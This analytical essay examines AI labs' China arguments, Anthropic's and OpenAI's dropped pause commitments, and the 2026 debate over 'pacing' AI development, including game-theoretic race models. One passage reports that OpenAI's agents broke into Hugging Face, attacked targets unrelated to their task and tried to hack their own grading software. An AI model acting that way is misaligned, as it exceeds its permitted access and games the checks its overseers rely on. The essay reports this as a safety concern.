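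Anthropic could easily have used the China argument by warning that customers in Europe or Japan would turn to Chinese models, but its main objections, as reported at the time, were about evidence and procedure. Anthropic had demanded controls on Nvidia's products but objected to controls on its own, which a critic might find inconsistent. However, the chip controls are aimed at China, while the June order covered every foreigner, including citizens of the democracies that Amodei wants in his coalition. In December, Chhabra had asked Congress to consider restricting Chinese companies' access to all frontier models, including Anthropic's.

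The episode was more awkward for the administration, which had declined to enforce Biden's general controls on model weights, then used its export powers against two specific models without first publishing a standard that developers could have met.

### Who accepted a cost

Astral Codex Ten accuses industry leaders of stressing the race with China to avoid regulation and then selling China their best technology. The accusation partly combines different companies. OpenAI and Meta have cited China when opposing state laws, but neither sells chips. A fairer test is to ask of each company where its own argument pointed against its interest:

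| Company | Step justified by China | Its interest | Where the argument pointed the other way | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tighter chip controls | Weaker Chinese rivals | Selling Claude to Chinese-owned companies abroad | It refused them from September 2025 |
| OpenAI | Faster data centre construction, federal override of state laws, fair use | Lower costs and fewer rules | Serving developers in China | It cut them off |
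| Meta | Freedom to release open-weight models | More developers using its technology | Chinese labs and military researchers could use Llama | It kept releasing Llama |
| Nvidia | Chip sales to China | $2.4 billion in one quarter | Large sales would shrink the lead in compute | It lobbied for sales, then stopped without giving a reason |
| Cloud companies | Looser limits on chips for foreign data centres | Growth abroad | Renting chips to Chinese companies | The government restricted it in November 2026 |

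Anthropic's refusal to serve Chinese customers is the clearest sacrifice. The company already barred users in China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere that are majority-owned by Chinese entities. This excludes ordinary businesses that would have paid for Claude and had no interest in copying it. Chhabra said Anthropic had put national security ahead of its near-term profit.

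The ban also protects Anthropic from more than distillation, because Chinese law can compel companies to share data with the state. In the same month, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its programming tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations. A ban on Chinese-owned customers doesn't stop spies who hide their identity, but it makes suspicious accounts easier to refuse. Chhabra wanted Congress to consider similar limits for the whole industry, which would have spared Anthropic the disadvantage of acting alone. Anthropic still lost revenue because of the ban, though it was less strict about autocracies when it needed capital from the Gulf.

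OpenAI gave up less when it cut off developers in China. ChatGPT had never been available there, so the company lost little business, and the cutoff made its models harder to copy.

Meta can reply that after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, withholding Llama would have denied China little and pushed developers worldwide towards Chinese models. That is a reasonable defence of its later releases. It is a weaker defence of the earlier ones, made when Llama was among the best open models available and at least one Chinese lab had copied its design.

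Cloud companies are harder to judge because they gain from some export controls and lose from others. Microsoft publicly urged the Trump administration to relax the AI Diffusion Rule, warning that countries short of American chips would turn to China. But as the Institute for Progress points out, cloud companies would lose Chinese customers if Nvidia could sell to those customers directly. They therefore do best under rules that keep chips out of China but let American companies build data centres everywhere else. The November rule comes close to that for the five countries it singles out, since it exempts American companies from the new licences.

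Nvidia would reject its row in the table, because selling to China fits the aim of spreading American technology. But the H200 and the Blackwell chips use much of the same memory and packaging capacity, so when chips are scarce, a Chinese order can delay an American or Japanese one. A company that cared most about spreading American technology would then serve the other customers first, unless it could show that the Chinese order took no supply from them.

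Nvidia has also appealed to the American lead, as William Dally did before the Senate in 2023, yet it later spent months lobbying to sell chips that would reduce that lead. It stopped selling AI chips to China in November 2026, but it is unclear whether it had concluded that the sales were bad for America or that they had become bad for Nvidia. The company's new chair, Harvey Jones, said only that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The halt came amid scrutiny of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed.

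## Dropped commitments in 2026, and whether one lab's restraint changes the gap

When Anthropic turned away Chinese-owned customers, it lost sales but kept developing models at full speed. A unilateral pause commitment is a company's promise to stop developing or releasing models under stated conditions, whatever its rivals do. Keeping that promise could harm the company much more than the lost sales did. Anthropic ended its commitment in February 2026. Two months later, OpenAI published new principles that left out its old promise to stop competing with a safer project that was close to AGI. Both companies had competitors in mind, but neither named China in its explanation.

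### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy listed dangerous abilities that future models might have, such as helping people make biological weapons, and matched them with increasingly strict safeguards. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the next set of safeguards in place in time. But Anthropic could revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments.

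The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Anthropic called this a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet.

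Anthropic (2026) gave more specific reasons in its announcement. It often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one of its thresholds. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but longer laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Federal action on safety had also been slow, and one company might be unable to provide some of the strictest safeguards alone. The RAND Corporation had described security that could stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

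This explanation describes foreign governments as possible thieves, not as rival developers. Firstpost reported that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor, a company executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Those competitors could include Chinese labs, but the complaint about regulation fits American rivals better, because an American law could force OpenAI and Google to pause but not DeepSeek.

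The China argument may still have contributed indirectly to Anthropic's decision to end its commitment. Anthropic wrote that policy had shifted towards "AI competitiveness and economic growth". OpenAI and Meta had pressed for lighter rules by warning about China, and the lack of rules then became one of Anthropic's reasons.

Anthropic published the revision on the day of Pete Hegseth's ultimatum over the Pentagon's contract terms. However, the revision was a complete rewrite that needed the board's approval, so it was probably well under way by then, and it dealt with different restrictions from those in the contract dispute.

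The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained or until it no longer has a significant lead. It will also delay to match its competitors' safeguards if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for the model's safety.

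The first situation will be rare if the leading labs stay within months of each other. The second requires every relevant competitor to be careful, so one careless lab would release Anthropic from the commitment. That lab could be Chinese, but only if it had such a model or was about to build one.

Anthropic also set some limits on using its rivals as an excuse. If it concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk but proceeds partly because other companies' models are also dangerous, it must explain the comparison in a risk report. If that comparison plays a major role, the company's board and the trust that helps oversee it must both approve the report.

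In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Any company has that freedom, but the old commitment mattered most when Anthropic would have preferred to continue.

### OpenAI's promise to assist, and its rule on relaxing safeguards

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April 2026, set out five principles for OpenAI but didn't repeat the Charter's promise to stop competing and start assisting. Altman expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This allows for a slowdown without specifying what would trigger one, and it doesn't oblige OpenAI to help a rival that gets ahead. Altman promised to be open about when, how and why the company's principles change, but he didn't explain why the Charter's promise was left out.

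He also did not mention China. He described the danger as "a small handful of companies" controlling superintelligence. Euronews (2026), reporting on the omission, named Anthropic as one of OpenAI's major competitors.

The project most likely to have qualified for help as "value-aligned" was another American lab, so the omission mainly frees OpenAI from having to help a domestic competitor. Competition with China is a poor reason for that, because the United States would probably have moved further ahead if OpenAI had put its researchers and chips behind the leading American lab.

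OpenAI had allowed for weaker safeguards a year earlier. In April 2025, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the company might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections. To do so under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the other developer has done and conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are more protective.

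Here too OpenAI referred only to "another frontier AI model developer". It had shown it was willing to name China a month earlier, when it cited the country throughout its requests to the White House.

This rule nevertheless has a more plausible connection to China than the other two changes. If a Chinese lab publishes the weights of a model that can help someone build a weapon, nobody can withdraw it, and a refusal by ChatGPT then prevents less harm. An American open-weight model would have the same effect. But this reasoning only applies to misuse by people. A poorly controlled Chinese model doesn't make OpenAI's own agents any safer, so it gives OpenAI no reason to relax its precautions against them.

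The rule drew criticism when it appeared (Fortune, 2025). It requires OpenAI to stay more protective than the rival, which prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer. But if every lab adopted it, they could all lower their safeguards until they were only slightly better than those of the least careful one.

### A three-month pause

Suppose, for illustration, that the best American model is six months ahead of the best Chinese model, that the second American lab is one month behind the first, and that each lab that keeps working makes one month of progress every month. The table shows what happens if only the leading American lab pauses, with progress measured in months from the best Chinese model's starting point. The last column shows the American lead if every American lab pauses instead.

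| Months since the pause began | Leader (paused) | Second American lab | Best Chinese lab | American lead, leader pauses alone | American lead, all American labs pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

During the first month, the US lead over China shrinks by the same amount whether only the leading American lab pauses or all of them do. If only the leader pauses, the second lab then catches up and takes over, and the US lead stops shrinking. If the leader pauses for *p* months and the second lab starts *g* months behind, the US lead falls by the smaller of *p* and *g*. If every American lab pauses for *p* months, it falls by *p*.

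The leader does much worse than the country. It starts one month ahead of its domestic rival and ends two months behind, a loss of three months, while the national lead falls by one month. That gives the company a strong commercial reason not to pause, but most of what it loses goes to another American company.

Anthropic likewise wrote in June 2026 that a one-lab pause "would change who the front-runner is" but would accomplish much less than a joint one, according to Dawn. In November Dario Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. He called this a substantial sacrifice because American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", as quoted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a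 speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) also reported that more than 100 employees were moving to safety work.

By the formula, a complete six-week stop would reduce the American lead by at most six weeks, and by only two if another American lab were two weeks behind. Anthropic delayed one stage of one model, so its other research could continue and the delay probably reduced the lead by less.

OpenAI had slowed down by itself in August, after the break-in at Hugging Face and early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. It paused reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good results, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" from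 tighter security. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity. It didn't discuss whether the slowdown would help China.

Both companies had therefore given themselves more freedom to keep going and then slowed down anyway. This shows that competition, whether from China or from each other, had not made a pause impossible. It doesn't make the old commitments redundant, since each company chose the length of its own delay.

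A pause by one lab also achieves little, for the same reason that it barely sets the country back. In the example, the second lab reaches each new level of ability one month after the leader would have, so the world gains only one month to prepare. If the second lab is less careful, that month may not be a net gain. The leader can still make its own models safer, which matters because a lab's agents can break into other companies' systems even if the lab isn't in first place.

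### What the example leaves out

The second lab may not keep up its pace once it is in front. It may have been learning from the leader's products and published research, and would now have to make more discoveries itself. If it moved at half speed after catching up, it would reach 7 in the table instead of 8, and the American lead would fall by two months.

Some of the leader's researchers and customers would probably move to its rivals. Most would go to other American companies, and export controls would stop the leader's spare chips from going to China. These moves would help the second lab and reduce the national loss, but they would make the pause more damaging for the leader. The exception would be customers who switched to Chinese open-weight models, and losing them would matter more to someone who wants the world to use American technology than to someone who wants America to reach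 AGI first.

Chinese labs also learn from American ones, through distillation and published ideas. If a third of their progress came from this and stopped as soon as a pause began, a three-month pause by all American labs would reduce the American lead by two months instead of three. That progress probably wouldn't stop right away, because a lab six months behind still has plenty of existing American work to copy, so a short pause might slow Chinese labs only later, if at all.

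Delaying a release is different from stopping research. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months. A limited release gives distillers fewer chances to copy a model, even if the developer keeps using it internally. Time spent on security may also protect the lead. Anthropic's six-week delay was partly to secure its model weights. In the example, a Chinese lab that stole the leader's weights would close the whole six-month gap at once.

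The example also depends on at least two American labs being ahead of China. Artificial Analysis scored Moonshot's K3.1 Pro behind only Anthropic's best model. If that score reliably measured overall ability, a long pause by Anthropic could have given China the lead. But the earlier Kimi K3's weak results in hacking tests suggest that the second American lab was stronger relative to China than the score implies.

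If all American labs pause, no domestic rival can take over, and the size of the starting gap matters far more. A three-month pause would eliminate the lead Raschka estimated but leave five months of the one CAISI estimated. The China argument is a serious objection to such a pause, particularly if a government can't check whether Chinese labs are slowing down too. The extra safety may still be worth losing several months of the lead, but supporters of the pause would have to argue for that.

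The labs' positions partly reflect this difference. Anthropic said in June that it would support a pause if well-resourced labs "in multiple countries" stopped under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said that no single lab or company should decide the pace of AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), which is an argument about authority. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected stopping or pausing AI development in general, citing the danger of authoritarian states building AI first.

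An American law that made every lab pause would remove most of the leader's commercial disadvantage, but it would shorten America's lead by as much as three months instead of one. Amodei argued in September that a coordinated slowdown could avoid both losses. In the example, that would require China to slow down too, or some other measure to hold it back.

A lab's pause might also persuade other American labs to stop. The national loss would then approach three months, but the safety benefit would grow too. A company that argues pausing alone is pointless because nobody would follow can't easily also argue that it would hand China the lead, since the second American lab would preserve most of that lead if nobody followed.

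### The fear of losing influence

The labs' better reply is that a company loses its influence over safety if it falls behind. OpenAI made a version of this argument in its Charter, and Anthropic gave it as a reason for ending the pause commitment. The argument would apply even if no Chinese lab existed.

Amodei's second essay gives the fullest explanation of this influence. He calls it a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that a careful practice is possible and competitors feel pressure to copy it. When recruits choose Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He thinks this works best for the leading company, though he adds in a footnote that it still works to some extent for others.

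The history of the scaling policy supports the footnote. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own in 2023. GovAI adds that such frameworks became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. OpenAI's GPT-4 was ahead of Anthropic's best model in September 2023, but Anthropic was close enough for others to take it seriously, and that seems to have been sufficient. Its rivals may also have had their own reasons to write safety policies, so Anthropic's example may not be the only cause.

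The lab's stronger market position didn't bring the federal safety rules it wanted either. The lab said that the government had put more emphasis on competitiveness by 2026, and that the lab's own thresholds had done little to create agreement about the risks. Being a leading lab may help it get policymakers to listen, but evidently doesn't guarantee much influence over policy.

Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission, and that its record supports the strategy. If so, a lab can lose some ground without losing its influence. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz is less impressed by that record, saying in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic makes such sacrifices on some occasions but not on others. He adds that a company can promote good practices from second place, and that by racing for first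 place it encourages the others to race.

Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field, so the influence a lab gains must be weighed against the time everyone loses, and nobody has measured either. A lab two months behind could still study models almost as powerful as the leader's and recruit people who care about safety. A lab two years behind might struggle to pay for computing power, keep its researchers or get officials to listen. Fear of losing influence is therefore a good reason not to stop for years, but a much weaker reason to refuse a pause of six weeks or three months.

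The argument is also harder to use when the lab protects its position by giving up the practice it wanted others to copy. In 2023 Anthropic hoped its competitors would follow its example, the most demanding part of which was the promise to pause. It can still try to persuade them to publish risk reports and invite outside reviewers, but it will find it harder to ask them for a promise to pause that it won't make itself.

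## The slowdown debate of autumn 2026

Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei pide que se frene el desarrollo de la IA* that in January 2026 Dario Amodei thought slowing AI down was basically impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. On 12 September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", asking the whole industry to slow down. He still worried about autocracies, but he now treated that worry as a limit on how far democracies could slow down.

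Amodei said he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development over the summer and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the software that graded them. They did little damage, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could hijack computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

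He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive people or carry out attacks, so researchers would have learned little by studying them. Now he believed that an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if labs spent it on alignment.

His plan had three steps. First, each frontier lab would give outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, roughly the same access as employees, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress, with government help where the law made such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify that those governments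 were complying.

Amodei called this "pacing" and stressed that it didn't mean halting progress. Two months later, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what the word meant in practice. Opponents could therefore attack plans no one had proposed, and supporters could promise benefits that might never arrive.

### The lead as a budget

As Bauschard summarises it, Amodei's condition was that AI companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. In 2024 Amodei had used the danger of an authoritarian lead to argue that democracies should scale quickly. He now used the same danger to define how long they could slow down to work on safety.

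If American labs slowed down, the time they could gain for safety work before Chinese labs caught up would equal their current lead. If they dropped to half their pace while Chinese labs kept up theirs, a three-month lead, which is Raschka's estimate, would last six months and gain them three months for safety work. An eight-month lead, which is CAISI's estimate, would last sixteen months and gain them eight. A gentler slowdown would last longer but gain no more time. Under either estimate, the gain is less than the year or two that Amodei wanted.

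Amodei therefore needed a longer lead over China or slower Chinese AI progress, and he asked for both. In May, Anthropic had hoped for a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would be just about enough. But that was a forecast for 2028, and Amodei was worried about the next six to twelve months.

The condition is also only as precise as the measurement of the gap, so a lab can cite a low estimate to justify hurrying or a high one to justify waiting.

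Parrack thinks months are the wrong measure of the American lead. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast if both started from equal capability. Such a lab could slow to the Chinese speed and keep its lead indefinitely. Parrack adds that if China put half its compute into research, the United States could match that amount and still have about 17 times as much compute left as China for running AI in the economy and the armed forces. That ratio assumes that only one American lab matches China's research compute, and it would fall to 14 if four labs each did so.

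If American labs were already working 1.9 times as fast as Chinese labs, though, their lead should be growing by about half a month every month. Epoch AI's average estimate of the lead grew by only one month over about seven months. The most likely explanation is that Chinese labs save time by copying, which more American compute doesn't prevent. Parrack's argument will get stronger as AI does more of the research and chips matter more. For now, it is safer to assume that America leads by a few months and won't regain any time it gives up by slowing down.

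### Support and criticism

The same day, Sam Altman and Elon Musk said they shared Amodei's concerns, according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Altman also told Fortune that he would delay OpenAI's stock market listing until at least 2027 because of safety concerns.

President Trump responded the next day at his golf resort in Ireland, saying that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI, wins". He blamed the warnings on "negative forces" that he didn't identify. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reported that he also thought winning would help deal with the risks. House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China", and that he would rather have the companies take the lead on safety. Scott Bessent said that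 month that America couldn't pause because China wouldn't. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026), published in the British magazine UnHerd, sided with Trump.

Amodei had designed his condition to meet this objection, since American labs would stay ahead if they slowed by less than their lead. Trump and Johnson would have to argue that the lead is smaller than it looks, or that nobody could tell when it was gone. The second argument is a good one because estimates of the lead differ so widely, but neither man made it. Amodei said he agreed with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, so they disagreed only about whether America could safely give up any of its own lead.

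David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, made an argument that didn't rely on China. He told Altman and Amodei to "go ahead" if their unreleased models scared them, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He also suspected that they feared lawsuits over damaging cyberattacks. Sacks had a point about permission, since one lab slowing down does the country little harm while another American lab is close behind. But he did not address Amodei's second step, in which all the American labs would slow together and the lead over China would shrink.

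Other critics saw self-interest. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial racing made AI more dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. His accompanying newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), added that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the sale. Karpf also rejected Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks, arguing that banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish them, while METR can't punish Anthropic.

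In Beijing, Global Times likewise saw commercial motives. Bauschard instead thought Amodei had contradicted himself by warning that AI might escape human control and then assuming that China's AI would obey its government. This isn't quite fair, because Amodei wrote that Chinese projects would risk losing control of their AI, and that if they avoided this, they could dominate democracies by force. Bauschard makes a stronger point when he says that Amodei asserted the military danger without explaining it.

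On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories objected that the company warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the fact that Anthropic had dropped its pause commitment in February. Twelve days later Amodei published a sequel to his essay, maintaining that Anthropic's record justified its strategy of staying near the front.

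### The November sequel

Amodei now proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI may improve itself, and pacing in general. The law would let the government block a model's release, or even a lab's internal use of it, if the danger to the public was unacceptable. This largely answers Karpf's point about penalties. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei also wanted to let states pass stricter laws in most areas and to keep companies liable for harm even if they complied with the federal law.

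Under the speed limit, the most specific part, a lab that finishes a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic said it would try a 14-day wait as an experiment. It had also begun working with embedded evaluators and delayed the pretraining of one model.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated how long these measures would delay advanced AI. He assumed that the waiting period began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, however small. Waiting the full 60 to 90 days each time would delay AI that can do all of a lab's research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Waiting 14 days each time would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. The six-week pretraining delay would delay dangerous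 abilities by only two or three days. Lifland warns that these are middle values from very wide ranges.

If Chinese labs were not delayed, the proposed law would use up two thirds of a three-month US lead by the first milestone and put the US behind by the second. With an eight-month lead, the US would still be ahead at both. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei responds that the US has room for reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back, including three bills on chip controls.

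Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, far more than any American lead would allow. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and Beijing was determined to race, he would resume research "as slowly as possible without losing to China", which brings him back to Amodei's condition.

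### When restraint pays

Whether China would join a slowdown depends partly on whether it would gain from one. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) modeled that choice mathematically. Two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but the group published its formulas, so anyone can check the results.

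Two states compete to build superintelligence, and each chooses to race or to pause. A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, while a pausing state that wins has no such risk. Racing is faster and adds 0.15 to a state's capability. Winning safely is worth 1, and when the winner takes everything, losing safely is worth 0. A loss of control is worth −*C* to both states, whoever caused it. If *C* is 2, for example, catastrophe is twice as far below defeat as defeat is below victory.

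Luck also matters. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

1 / (1 + *e*^(−Δ/σ))

where Δ is its lead in capability and σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. Call the rival's chance of winning *q*. A state whose rival pauses does better to pause as well if

*C* ≥ *q*(1 − *e*^(−0.15/σ)) / 0.15 − 1

and a state whose rival races does better to pause anyway if

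*C* ≥ 0.85*q*(*e*^(0.15/σ) − 1) / 0.15 − 1.

With σ at 0.1, one of the values that Roussel and colleagues used, the formulas give these results:

| Lead (Δ) | Leader's chance if both choose alike | Both race | Both race or both pause, depending on trust | Leader pauses, follower races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | *C* below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 73% | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
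| 0.3 | 95% | never | never | below 3.9 | above 3.9 |

The bottom row supports Amodei's idea that a lead can make caution possible. Against a racing follower, a leader that also races wins 95% of the time but loses control in 15% of those cases, so it wins safely 81% of the time. If it pauses, it wins 82% of the time, and all of those victories are safe. Near parity, neither state has a large enough lead to pause, and both race unless they fear catastrophe much more than defeat.

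But a longer lead makes China less willing to join. At parity, the follower will match a pause once *C* reaches 1.6. At a lead of 0.3, it won't do so until *C* reaches 3.9, because racing is its only real chance of winning. Amodei wants chip controls to lengthen the lead and diplomacy to slow China down, but in this model the controls make the diplomacy harder. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Salib and Simon Goldstein reached a similar conclusion without a model. They expect China to refuse any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so they think Washington must be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI progress to get a deal.

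It also takes less fear of catastrophe to make both states pause if winning brings less than total domination, or if the route to superintelligence is less certain. Doubling σ at parity lowers the first threshold from 1.6 to 0.8 and the second from 8.9 to 2.2.

Roussel and colleagues call the cautious choice a moratorium, but in their model somebody still builds superintelligence when both states pause. The choice therefore resembles careful development, and Amodei's pacing, more than a ban. The model also favors caution, because pausing removes the risk completely. It has only one round, and both governments place the same value on catastrophe.

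The last assumption matters because *C* depends on what governments believe. As evidence that concern is rising, the paper cites open letters from scientists, the safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023, and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed building superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. But Trump said in September that what people were warning about wouldn't happen. In this model, a president who thinks that, and also thinks that whoever wins AI wins, will race unless his lead is large.

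*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, from October, argues without equations that the United States might lose the race, that the race might start a war, and that people might lose control of AI. The paper says war could come through miscalculation. Governments can count missiles but not AI capabilities, so each side could believe it was ahead. A country that feared losing its nuclear deterrent might also let AI decide when to launch. The paper treats a deliberate attack to stop a rival's AI project as less likely, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late.

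The paper also questions whether anyone would use the lead to improve safety. Aschenbrenner's plan to "cash in" some of the lead on alignment work requires a government that considers alignment important, and the paper finds little sign of this in the Trump administration. The same objection applies to Amodei's condition, which limits how much democracies may slow down but can't make them do so.

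### Checking that the other side has slowed

A government that slows down needs some reason to believe its rival has done the same. Roussel and colleagues discuss verification only in a footnote, but the confidence a state would need can be calculated from their model. At parity, with *C* at 2, a state should pause only if it is at least 79% sure that its rival is pausing. The threshold falls to 48% when *C* is 3 and to 13% when *C* is 6. Inspections therefore don't have to be perfect, and the two governments can tolerate a higher risk of cheating the more they both fear losing control.

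Large data centres are hard to hide, and inspectors can count the chips in them. A limit on research compute would also require inspectors to tell whether those chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a new model, which is much harder. Embedded evaluators could tell, and Amodei considers them the key to verifying any promise to slow down. But China would have to admit them to its own labs, and the United States would have to let China check American ones, where it might learn how the best models work. The October paper predicts that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, at which point counting chips in large data centres won't be enough.

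The paper therefore puts more hope in cooperation that needs no inspection. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it didn't want Soviet weapons to go off by accident. No country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has the same reason to share its alignment research. Sharing it wouldn't slow anyone down, but it would make any race less dangerous.

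Supporters of racing can use the model to make a strong reply to the case for restraint. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 15% if two equal states race. If one pauses and the other doesn't, that chance falls only to 12%, while the pausing state's chance of winning drops from 50% to 18%. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, whom Roussel and colleagues quote, warned that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", and pointed to Alibaba's plan to spend more than $53 billion on a route to superintelligence. His argument works against a pause by America alone, but to argue against a mutual pause he would also have to show that China would refuse or cheat.

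### What the governments did

In mid-September, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) judged that global cooperation was unlikely before a major incident. The US and Chinese governments were already preparing a dialogue on AI, with Bessent leading the American side. The Center for American Progress wanted them to discuss loss of control and begin talking about how to moderate the speed of development, but warned against expecting a treaty. When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the White House announced steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

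Domestically, according to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated industry-wide steps similar to his own plan for embedded evaluators. He still wanted a law to require them.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. Bessent said they had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, although Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this.

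Neither a hotline nor a promise to keep people in charge of weapons requires either country to slow down, so the talks don't refute Bessent's claim that the Chinese won't pause. That claim will remain untested until Washington offers a slowdown that it would also have to observe. The talks do count against the broader claim that Beijing can't be persuaded to agree to anything on AI safety. A hotline could also give each side some early practice in judging whether the other reports honestly.
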